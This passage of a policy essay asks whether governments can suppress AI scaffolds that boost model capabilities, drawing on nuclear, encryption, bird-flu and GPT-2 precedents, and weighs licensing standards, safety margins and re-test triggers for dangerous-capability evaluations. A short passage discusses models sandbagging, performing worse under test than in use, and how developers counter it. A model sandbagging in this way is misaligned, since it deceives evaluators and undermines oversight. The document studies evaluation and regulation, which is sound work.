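The injunction bound the magazine but not the many other people who had become interested in the subject. *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Parker, 2009), an encyclopedia article about the case, describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator to point out published sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a private citizen, set out the secret in a letter to another senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed Hansen's letter in full on 16 September 1979, according to *The Progressive*'s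 own account, *Wrestling with Leviathan*. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the injunction, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

Secrecy had kept an accurate description of the bomb out of print since the early 1950s, while most of the people who knew the design worked for governments. The lawsuit kept it out of print for about six more months and attracted a lot of attention. No appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

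A government that wanted to stop a scaffold this way would have a weaker case. Warren called the Atomic Energy Act the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, and Congress has passed no such act for AI. The government would also find it hard to prove immediate and irreparable harm from a program that makes a model somewhat better at finding software flaws, especially if defenders want to use it too.

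### Why a bomb design is not enough

Even a complete design may be of limited use to people who lack the skill to build from it. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue this in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (an earlier version appeared as a journal article in 1995). They studied tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully put into words, by interviewing nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories and comparing the histories of several bomb programmes. Their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches with a long list of instructions.

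The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much of this skill they would need. By early 1943 they understood the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and their first plan called for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Much of the work was engineering, such as casting explosive charges without cracks or bubbles and setting the charges off at almost exactly the same moment.

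Countries that tried to copy nuclear weapons had similar trouble. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and needed four years to build their version, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain took five years, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Its engineers never managed to stop the explosive parts from shrinking unevenly, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a tested design, but Pakistan still spent several years getting the explosive system to work.

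This is good evidence that a lot of work remains after a country has a blueprint, but it does not show how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce plutonium, which takes years by itself. The first test in every overseas programme also seems to have succeeded, which MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge is evidence against their view. They also accept that later programmes benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible, and that a crude device might require much less skill. Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop.

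A rough formula shows why the argument applies poorly to scaffolds. Suppose a group can look for a design and gather materials at the same time, and must then learn to make the design work. The total time is

$$T = \max(T_d, T_m) + T_s$$

where $T_d$ is the time to get the design, $T_m$ the time to get the materials and $T_s$ the time to acquire the skill. Fuchs reduced $T_d$ to almost nothing for the Soviet Union, but $T_m$ and $T_s$ still came to about four years. Someone who wants to use a published scaffold with an open-weight model can download both in an afternoon, and the program usually runs without much practice. $T_m$ and $T_s$ are then close to zero, so nearly all of the delay comes from $T_d$.

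Secrecy is more valuable for a dangerous scaffold than for a bomb design, because little else would stop someone who has a suitable model and a few chips from using the scaffold. Publishing it therefore does more damage than publishing a bomb design.

Unwritten skill still matters for inventing a new scaffold and for doing the task the scaffold supports. Someone with an excellent scaffold for planning biology experiments still has to carry them out. But equipment can replace such skill. Dennis's example is PCR, a method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine.

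Coding agents are starting to supply some of the skill needed to build scaffolds. MacKenzie and Spinardi would probably point to Iraq as a counterexample, since it bought furnaces, presses and computer programs for its bomb project but lacked people with the right skills. But a coding agent can make up for missing skills better than a furnace can, because it can read the error message when its program fails and try again.

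### Encryption software

Encryption software is a closer comparison, because it works as soon as someone copies it. The US government treated strong encryption as a munition until 1996, when it moved most of the licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The government wanted foreign governments, terrorists and criminals to keep using codes that American agencies could break.

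In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the version of a program that people can read and edit) as a printed book.

The book took advantage of export rules that required a licence for source code on a floppy disk but not for the same code in print. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, but doing so would have meant censoring books.

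The controls had more effect on companies. American browser makers, for example, shipped foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys, which were short enough for researchers to break by trying every possible key. Many ordinary users abroad had weak encryption for years, although people who wanted strong encryption could download PGP. A similar rule for scaffolds might keep the best ones out of commercial products for a while, and so reduce the number of casual users, but it would do less to stop people who plan to break the law anyway.

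Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, found a more basic problem with the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These are common programs that turn data into a short string that is very hard to reverse. To show that the distinction made no sense, Bernstein wrote Snuffle, less than four printed pages of code that turns such a function into an encryption system.

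A regulator of frozen models faces much the same difficulty. A hash function was legal and harmless, but a few pages of code gave it a capability the government wanted to control. A model below the compute cap is also legal, and a scaffold may give it a capability the cap was meant to prevent. Controlling every hash function would have affected many ordinary programs, just as controlling every capable model would affect most AI users.

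### What American courts held about source code

Bernstein asked the State Department for permission to publish Snuffle. The department replied that Bernstein would need a licence for the code, for a scientific paper about it and for a set of instructions in English, although it later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. It held that the licensing system for encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, for three reasons taken together:

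- It applied directly to scientific expression, because cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other.
- It gave officials boundless discretion, since they could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy interests.
- It lacked safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer a case to the president, but the president had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

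The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no view on object code, the form of a program that a computer can run directly. The dissenting judge thought that encryption code is mainly a tool, and that most people who export it want to use it rather than discuss it.

The ruling never became a lasting precedent because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the government announced new plans before the rehearing could take place. In January 2000 it relaxed the rules to let people post most publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government. A district court dismissed Bernstein's renewed challenge in 2003 because the government had made no concrete threat to enforce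 the new rules.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court left the encryption export rules in place and sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the amended version.

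The *Junger* court also said that judges should take account of what code does by applying intermediate scrutiny, which allows a restriction on speech if it serves an important government interest and meets certain other conditions. The government has to show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it directly and materially. National security can outweigh free speech, but the court found that the record in Junger's case did not settle whether it did.

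*Junger* is still a precedent in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. But the leading AI companies are mostly in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and neither opinion binds judges there. American courts have therefore not established a general right to publish code.

A law on scaffolds could avoid some of the faults the Ninth Circuit found. Congress could define the dangerous capabilities, give officials a short deadline and let authors appeal to a judge. The test in *Junger* might be harder to pass. If similar scaffolds were available abroad, or a coding agent could write one in a few hours, the government would struggle to show that blocking one publication materially reduced the harm.

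Prompts are probably even harder to restrict than code. The *Bernstein* majority thought the English instructions for Snuffle were, if anything, closer to the core of free speech than the program. It also said that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to restrain speech. A prompt is ordinary language that controls a computer, which is almost exactly what the judges imagined.

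### The bird flu papers

At a conference in Malta in September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that a form of the H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at universities in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had a similar result. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the most sensitive details. The journals delayed publication, and leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments.

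The board changed its mind in March 2012, but the Dutch government still required Fouchier to get an export licence. The debate in the United States had surprised the government, which saw the licence as its only tool, according to UNODA's *Gain of Function Debate* (2021). European rules required a licence to send certain information about listed pathogens abroad, and the paper was to appear in *Science*, an American journal. PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012) reports that Fouchier at one point vowed to submit the paper without a licence, but then applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

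Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in early May and Fouchier's in *Science* in June, nine months after the conference. The actual delay was shorter, since journals take months to review and edit any paper. The licence requirement probably accounted for a few weeks of the delay.

The dispute continued in the Dutch courts, where a district court ruled in September 2013 that the government had been right to require a licence, according to *Flu Researcher Ron Fouchier Loses Legal Fight Over H5N1 Studies* (2013). An appeals court annulled this ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds, as *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains, so it remained unclear whether the requirement had been valid.

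The temporary restraint held because few people could get around it. The two teams with the results worked in secure laboratories, depended on grants and employers, and wanted to publish in leading journals. Nobody leaked the papers, and publication went ahead because the authorities allowed it. However, other virologists had already learned from the announcement in Malta that the experiment could succeed, much as DeepSeek learned from the launch of o1 where to look.

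Someone who writes a scaffold needs no secure laboratory and can publish without a journal. A licence requirement would also create far more work for officials. Fouchier warned that the Dutch ruling would require export permits for hundreds of papers a year across the EU, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. He also noted that the ruling did not apply to H7N9, another dangerous strain of bird flu, because the European list of pathogens omitted it. Officials can identify a virus by name, but they would have to judge what each new scaffold could do with each capable model.

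### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people might use it to produce misleading news or spam, so at first it released only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. OpenAI could not stop others from building a similar model.

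Two graduate students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, replicated the full GPT-2 model by August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding it. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, they had no background in language modelling and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing that Google gave them. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. They published their weights so that others could build on them. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, some of which also chose a staged release.

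Voluntary restraint spread to some extent. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) lists the company Hugging Face among those that considered the ethics of a release, and says that Hugging Face decided not to release the large model. But one group that disagreed was enough to make the model available. Other developers had already released larger models by the time OpenAI released the full version, as OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* acknowledged.

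The delay's effect is hard to judge. OpenAI used the time to study misuse with several universities and found no malicious use of the versions already released, though the model may never have been very dangerous. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had been a useful experiment. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, thought that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text written by other models.

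The replication of GPT-2 suggests that others would usually reproduce a secret scaffold in less than six months once they knew it existed and roughly how it worked. The students who replicated GPT-2 had to train a model with 1.5 billion weights, whereas the agent in the SelfSearch experiment developed a competitive scaffold for $4.03 in model costs, without training anything.

### Controls before and after publication

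Authorities could often act only because the author or publisher had told them about the work. *The Progressive* sent Morland's article to the Department of Energy, Bernstein and Junger asked whether they needed licences, and Fouchier announced his results at a conference before publishing them. Zimmermann released PGP without asking, and by the time prosecutors began investigating, people all over the world had copies. Most programmers would have no more reason than Zimmermann did to ask permission before publishing a new scaffold.

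Controlling work before publication therefore requires some point that the work has to pass through. Nuclear weapons designers needed security clearances and worked in a few government laboratories, and the flu researchers needed journals and grants. Among people who build scaffolds, employees of large AI companies are in the most similar position. A government could require these companies to review unusually powerful scaffolds before releasing them, which might delay some releases by months.

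Restrictions after publication did much worse. None of the four cases shows a government getting information back once it had spread, and trying can make matters worse. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that the lawsuit against *The Progressive* amounted to official confirmation of some of Morland's guesses. It also inspired others to search for more. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs, declassified by mistake, on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library. Similarly, a government that demanded the removal of one scaffold out of thousands would show people which one to copy.

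After the basic designs of nuclear weapons became public, governments could still control plutonium and highly enriched uranium. For a scaffold, the nearest equivalent to these materials is a capable model, but once the model's weights are public, people can copy them as easily as they can copy the scaffold.

A delay of even a few weeks could still be useful if defenders knew about the technique. Security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the software company and give it about 90 days to release a fix before they publish. Someone who discovered a dangerous scaffold could similarly share it with model providers, who could retest their models, and with the people who maintain vulnerable software. This would partly answer Cohen's objection, because defenders would have the scaffold during the delay. They might not get the full 90 days, though, because somebody else's coding agent could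 find the same technique the following week.

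## Whether a licence can require maximal elicitation

A government that cannot keep scaffolds secret could instead make developers plan for them. Its licensing authority would assume maximal elicitation, meaning that users will apply the best techniques, including some that nobody has found yet, to any model it licenses. This assumption is hard to turn into an enforceable rule, because a licence decision compares a test result with a limit, and nobody can test a model with a technique that has not been found.

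An authority could write the rule in at least three ways. It could require the developer to test with the best technique known at the time. It could ask what a particular kind of actor would achieve with a stated amount of money, skill and time. Or it could add a margin to the test result to allow for future techniques.

### Three possible standards

A requirement to test with the best known technique is the easiest rule to check, because an inspector can look up which public scaffolds score highest on similar tasks and ask why the developer used a worse one. But the rule has to cover more than the scaffold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on severe risks, contains a fairly complete version, in which testers use the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds currently available, and a variant that almost never refuses dangerous requests.

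This is much more than researchers usually do. Starace cites a 2026 audit by Gringras and Salahshoor of 4,766 papers that evaluate language models. At the time of its evaluation, the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on a general capability index. If this is Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year, the median paper was about nine months out of date. But even a test that fully meets the standard can be out of date a month later.

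If the authority tests what an actor with given resources could elicit, as Goemans and colleagues propose, the licence has to describe the actor. The authority could borrow some descriptions from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), although Anthropic uses them to define dangerous capabilities, not to decide how hard to test. For known chemical and biological weapons, the actor is a person or group with something like an undergraduate science degree. For new ones, it is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top programmes.

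One problem with this approach is that a test involves one team, whereas many teams will use the model after its release. Suppose that a team with the stated resources has a 5% chance of finding a scaffold that takes the model over the limit. The authority hires one such team, which will probably fail. If 100 similar teams then try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$$

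and the successful team can publish its scaffold for the other 99. The licence therefore has to assume that the actor also has whatever everybody else publishes, which brings back the problem of future techniques.

A margin deals with future techniques directly. Let *s* be the model's test score, *L* the limit and *m* the margin. The authority grants the licence only if

$$s + m \le L$$

Any official can apply this formula once somebody has chosen *m*, but there is very little evidence on how large *m* should be.

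### What the EU and the companies require

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to making good elicitation a legal duty. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives providers of models with systemic risk a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, summarises the relevant appendix. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Examples include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and more computation while the model runs.

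The Code therefore combines the test-day standard with the actor standard. It also expects a safety margin for improvements after the assessment, but does not set its size. A provider that tested with a plain ReAct loop while a much better scaffold was free to download would have trouble defending itself. The Commission would find it far harder to show that the provider should have predicted a scaffold that appeared three months later.

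Officials can check what went into a test more easily than whether the result is the most a model can do. For example, an inspector may be unable to tell whether 33% is a model's highest possible score, but can still find out that two people spent an afternoon on the test. METR (2025) has published sample text for companies that follow the Code, with separate parts on qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources.

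OpenAI's policies contain elements of all three standards. The *Preparedness Framework* tailors elicitation to the adversary in each threat model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU law, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI applies "appropriate safety margins" but does not give a number for them. It has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

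This approach can have serious consequences. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with such capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Eleven days later, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI may have had good reasons to do so, but a licensed company could not rewrite the conditions of its licence.

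According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, its testing rules used to set numerical requirements, including using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below danger thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements to match the expected efforts of adversaries and to estimate informally how later research would affect the results. It explained that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the right buffer.

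The main text of Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer contains an elicitation standard. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report every three to six months, which covers all its publicly available models and sets out the evidence on their capabilities. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but has no such commitment for when an outsider finds a better way to use an existing one. (It has a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53.)

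Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical capability level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025. The company also tries to give models the kind of scaffolding outside developers are likely to build. An alert threshold is effectively a margin, and it works only if the distance to the critical level is larger than the next improvement.

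In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based partly on risk management in aviation and nuclear power. They argue that danger thresholds should include safety margins, and that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed.

The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. On risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds, the median was 17%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion in that area would still reach only 39%, the lowest such ceiling of the four areas assessed. A regulator therefore cannot get a good rule on margins just by copying the best company.

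These scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more thoroughly than it promises. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the assessment. But a court would look at the written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It would be very difficult to fine a company for choosing a small margin if it had promised an "appropriate" one.

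### How large the margin should be

Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, made an early attempt to forecast how much later techniques would add. They took the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected from published papers and looked for a trend over time. In the simplest version of this approach, techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by *r* each year. A licence that lasts *T* years then needs a buffer of

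$$g = r^T$$

If *r* were 2, an 18-month licence would need a buffer of about 2.8, and a five-year licence would need a buffer of 32. But nobody has a good estimate of *r*. Eli and Joel describe their own estimates as very rough and acknowledge a lot of guesswork, some of it not well justified. They mainly concluded that the data were insufficient and that somebody should run experiments.

They wanted these experiments to show how well different techniques combine and how much they help on tasks related to dangerous capabilities, because an average over ordinary tasks may be misleading. Gains depend so much on the starting scaffold that probably no single value of *r* applies to every model and task.

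Goemans and colleagues think forecasting is especially promising for gains from extra computation while the model runs, because researchers are starting to find regular relationships between that computation and performance. They consider gains from new scaffolds harder to extrapolate. An authority could therefore calculate the part of the margin that covers extra computation from tests at several levels of computation, and guess cautiously at the rest. But Goemans and colleagues warn that it is currently difficult to base safety decisions on forecasts.

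An authority should also measure repeated attempts before it adds a margin. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time would stay well under a 50% limit even with a 20-point margin added, but ten independent attempts would probably include at least one success. Accounting for this does not require a forecast, because users can already retry.

### A model that passes at 33%

Suppose that a licence bars any model that scores above 50% on a set of hazardous tasks, such as breaking into simulated company networks. With the test scaffold, a new model scores 33%. Eight months later, somebody publishes a scaffold with which the same model scores 62%. Here is what each standard would have decided at the start:

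| Standard | Result the authority would have used | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Best known technique on test day | 33% | Licence |
| Actor with three engineers, three months and $100,000 for computing | Whatever the team achieved | Refusal only if the team got above 50% |
| Margin of 10 points | 43% | Licence |
| Margin of 20 points | 53% | Refusal |

The test-day standard gives the wrong answer even though everybody followed the rules. The actor standard might give the right one, since a team with three months could find the scaffold that somebody else later published, or a different one that works as well, but it could also find nothing. A margin larger than 17 points leads to a refusal. The new scaffold added 29 points, and an authority that had predicted this exactly would have had to refuse every model that scored above 21%.

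The numbers are similar to the coding result by Pimpale and colleagues that Starace cites. That study compared light and heavy elicitation of the same model, so a gap this large can arise without a new discovery. If the better scaffold had already been public on test day, the authority would have refused the licence under the test-day standard, provided that it insisted on the best scaffold rather than the developer's usual one. This is a good reason to enforce the standard strictly, even though it cannot cover future techniques.

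### Expiry dates and re-test triggers

An authority does not have to get everything right at the start if it can look again. A licence could expire after a fixed period, so that the developer has to repeat the test with the techniques of that day. It could also require a new test whenever a particular event occurs. In the example, the public scaffold appears in month 8, and the result depends on the schedule:

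| Rule | Tests after the licence | Time on the market above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| No re-test | None | Unlimited |
| Expiry after 12 months | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Expiry after 6 months | Months 6 and 12 | 4 months |
| Expiry after 3 months | Months 3, 6 and 9 | 1 month |
| Re-test within a month of an important new technique | Month 9 | 1 month |

The six-month licence does no better than the annual one here, because the model passes again in month 6 and the scaffold appears two months later. It would do better on average. If a technique is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay before the next test is half the interval between tests, which is six months for an annual licence and three for a six-month licence.

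Testing more often can also make each test less thorough. Anthropic used to do a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It extended this to six months in October 2024, after finding that the shorter schedule forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. With hurried tests every three months, the model in the example might still have scored 33% in month 9 if nobody had had time to set up the new scaffold.

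Requiring new tests only after a specified event avoids routine testing, but somebody has to define the event and notice when it happens. Anthropic's older rule also required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more operations. A new scaffold developed outside the company would not have triggered that requirement. OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier judgement no longer holds. Its examples of such grounds are further training, riskier integration into its own systems, and serious incidents. The general wording could cover somebody else's scaffold, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report.

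A licence could use a more specific trigger. For instance, every licensed model might have to be retested within 30 days if a public technique raised any comparable model's score by ten points on a harmless benchmark that tracks the hazardous tasks. OpenAI already records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer hold. An authority could ask for such a list with every application and write the conditions into the licence.

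Triggers do not work for techniques that people keep secret. An expiry date helps with these only if the testers happen to find the same technique. The two rules work best together, with triggers for published techniques and expiry dates for improvements that add up over time but are each too small to set off a trigger.

If a hosted model fails a new test, the provider would have to restrict or withdraw it. This might be hard on customers, who could lose a product because an outsider published a paper. They would need some notice, which would keep a model that exceeds the limit on the market for longer.

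### Whether anyone can prove a maximum

A sceptic could object that all of this still falls short of maximal elicitation. One successful run proves that a model can do a task, but failed runs, however many, can't prove that no scaffold would make it succeed. No developer could therefore get a licence that required proof of the maximum, and requiring only a statement that they had tried hard would exclude nobody.

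I think the objection is correct about proof, though other industries manage without it.

Under a bounded threat model, an AI developer has to show what a described actor could achieve, with a margin on top, rather than what anyone could ever achieve. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer shows that a wing holds one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, without having to prove that it can never break.

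The comparison with aircraft makes AI testing look more mature than it is, since engineers have measured the loads on wings for decades. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as something to aspire to. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI expects it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

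A licence can still require a record of the search. The developer would report which scaffolds it tried, how many hours and how much computing power it used, and how the best score rose over time. If the last month added nothing, the result is more reassuring than if the score was still climbing. But a plateau can also mean that the team ran out of ideas. For example, ARC-AGI-3 scores were low until OpenAI switched on two settings.

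A model may also sandbag, performing worse in tests than in real use. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans to respond by finding an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it. Evidence of sandbagging should therefore increase the margin in a licence.

Outside inspectors could make it harder for a developer to overstate its effort to elicit a model's capabilities. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to get access like an employee's. They could check whether the developer's own engineers get much better results from the model than the licence test did. If so, this would show, without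 a theory of elicitation, that the test did not find the maximum.

### The cost of caution

Wide margins would bar some useful models. In the example, a margin of 29 points would bar a model that scores 25% and might never get past 40%. Many hazardous skills are also useful for defence, since software maintainers need to find flaws before attackers do.

But a model that fails only because of the margin does not have to be banned. An authority could use the margin to decide which safeguards the model needs:

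- Up to 30%, the developer gets an ordinary licence.
- Between 30% and 50%, the developer may offer only a hosted version, with monitoring and identity checks for people who want to use it for hacking work.
- Above 50%, the developer may not release the model to the public.

The model that scored 33% would get the licence with safeguards, so it would already be protected when the better scaffold appeared in month 8, though its provider would then have to restrict it further. OpenAI's policy is similar at the lower of its two danger thresholds, where OpenAI may release a model once it has robust safeguards. Licensing such models with safeguards seems to be the best answer to the problem of wide margins, at least for hosted models.

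Testing costs could favour large companies, and Goemans and colleagues warn that licensing in general may do the same. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for just two of its models and put less work into the others. Anthropic's old 1% rule could be a much greater burden. If it meant 1% of training compute, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need 10^24 FLOP of elicitation, as much as MIRI's treaty would allow for an entire training run.

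A company that can afford to train such a model can probably afford the test too. If a law required licences from small companies that fine-tune other people's models or build scaffolds, the burden on them would be more serious. Shared test scaffolds would help. The UK AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, with ready-made versions of common tests. Starace, an independent researcher, used it to complete 5,907 test runs on five models.

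In the same experiment, a software fault interrupted many of the Claude runs. If every developer used one official scaffold, a fault like this could affect every licence at once. An official scaffold would also go out of date, and developers could train their models to look harmless in it. An authority should therefore treat it as a minimum and let testers add their own scaffolds. The authority would have to keep the most dangerous parts private to avoid publishing a good hacking tool.

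Automated search could make the actor standard cheaper. An authority that can afford only one human team could have coding agents run 100 searches for better scaffolds. This would reduce the problem of one test team facing 100 outside teams, but would not remove it, because copies of the same agent tend to try the same ideas.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to monitor new techniques. A public body could also take over this work and test all licensed models when a trigger applied. Small companies would then not need their own monitoring teams, and no company could avoid a new test by failing to notice a technique.

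### Stricter terms for open weights

Expiry dates and triggers are nearly useless once people have downloaded a model's weights. The authority therefore has to make one decision that covers the whole time the model will be useful to an attacker.

The test should be tougher if the developer plans to release the model's weights. OpenAI's policy is to fine-tune such a model during testing, since attackers could do the same. It also treats releasing the weights of an existing model as a change that can require a new assessment. A licence could adopt both rules, so that a developer could not use a licence for a hosted model to justify releasing its weights.

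The margin for open weights should also be larger because it has to last longer. Suppose, for illustration, that new techniques add ten points a year to the score of the model in the example. A six-month hosted licence needs a margin of five points, which brings the score to 38%, and the model passes. If attackers would still find the open weights useful after three years, an open licence needs a margin of 30 points. That brings the score to 63%, so the authority should refuse the open licence even though the model qualifies for a hosted one.

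How long the margin has to last depends on what other models are available, because refusing this one achieves much less once another developer has released an equally capable open-weight model. OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. An authority could apply similar conditions, but the least careful foreign developer would then influence its limit.

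A hosted model can also become open unintentionally if its weights are stolen. Eli and Joel point out that later enhancements matter when assessing stolen weights as well as published ones. A short hosted licence with a small margin is therefore safe only if the developer can keep the weights from being stolen, and an authority that doubts this should apply the larger margin from the start.
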